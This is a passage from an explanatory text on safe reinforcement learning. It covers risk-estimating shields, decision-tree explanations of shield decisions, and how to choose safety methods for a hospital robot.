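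The method can also be used to find and repair weaknesses. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to locate high-risk states and attacked the ordinary agent there. Forcing bad actions half of the time cut its safety by about 72%. Without retraining the original agent, they then added a shield that switches control to a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. Unlike Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, this one relies on a learned estimate and has no proof of safety.

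### Explaining the shield

A shield computed from a model can be as hard to read as the policy it protects, because it is usually a long table of states and permitted actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn that table into small decision trees. Their model includes probabilities, and they first calculate the risk of each action:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

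P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The risk of a state is the chance of a violation within the remaining steps if the agent follows the safest possible policy from there. The designer sets a threshold for acceptable risk, which sorts the states into four groups.

| State | Risk of its actions | Hospital example | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the threshold | Robot is clean and far from isolation | Every action |
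| Critical | Some above it | Robot is contaminated and at the ward door | Only actions within the threshold |
| Dangerous | All above it, but no violation yet | Robot is contaminated and sliding down a ramp towards the ward | The least risky action |
| Unsafe | Rule already broken | Robot is contaminated and in the ward | Nothing |

An operator can then ask for three levels of explanation. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the shield has ruled out keeping the current speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe within 5 metres. The third lists what could happen next. At its current speed the car would reach position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

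For a three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree covering the whole table had 555 nodes. With two levels of trees instead, the first-level tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45. A reader follows only one path through each tree. The trees are this small partly because people supplied useful measures, such as the distance to the nearest car.

The trees match the shield exactly, so their explanations are faithful in a way that a graph drawn from observed behaviour is not. They explain only why the shield blocked an action, not why the agent preferred one permitted action to another. If the model is wrong, the shield and the explanation will be wrong in the same way. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work.

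An operator could also misread the threshold as a limit on the total risk of a run. It limits the risk of each action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent keeps taking permitted risks, its total risk can exceed the threshold. Twenty independent risks of 5% give a 64% chance of at least one violation.

### Matching the method to the conditions

If the robot trains in a simulator, violations harm nobody, and Hamilton and colleagues' results support using a penalty, with or without a filter. If it trains in the building, only a shield or a similar limit on exploration can prevent the early violations. Either requires a usable model. A hospital has a floor plan for navigation, but no one could list everything that might happen when a robot lifts a patient, so a shield would be much harder to justify for lifting.

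The best method also depends on the form of the requirement. A shield suits "never enter the ward contaminated", but the robot has to learn a duty such as "wash before the next delivery". A limit on average collisions works better as a constraint.

An added component suits rules that change often. If the hospital closes a second ward to contaminated robots, it can recompute the shield without retraining the policy. However, the old policy may not have learned another route, and the robot could get stuck at the new barrier. If a filter might fail, or staff can switch it off, that is a reason to build the rule in as well and to test the agent without the filter.

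Whether to build explanations in or add them afterwards depends on who needs them. A nurse who sees only the robot's movements gets no help from a later report, so training or planning has to make the movements themselves understandable. An engineer investigating a blocked action can use Rieder and colleagues' trees. An engineer who has inherited an opaque policy may have to explain it afterwards and check the explanation against the policy's actions.

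Many designers can build the requirements in and also add a shield afterwards. Suppose the trained robot breaks the hygiene rule on 1% of its trips from isolation, and the shield fails to stop one violation in 20. If these failures are independent, the robot enters the ward contaminated on one trip in 2,000. But if the robot and the shield rely on the same door sensor, and that sensor misses one isolation visit in 20, neither can detect the contamination on those trips, and the robot enters the ward contaminated on about one trip in 20. The shield needs its own sensor to protect against that error.
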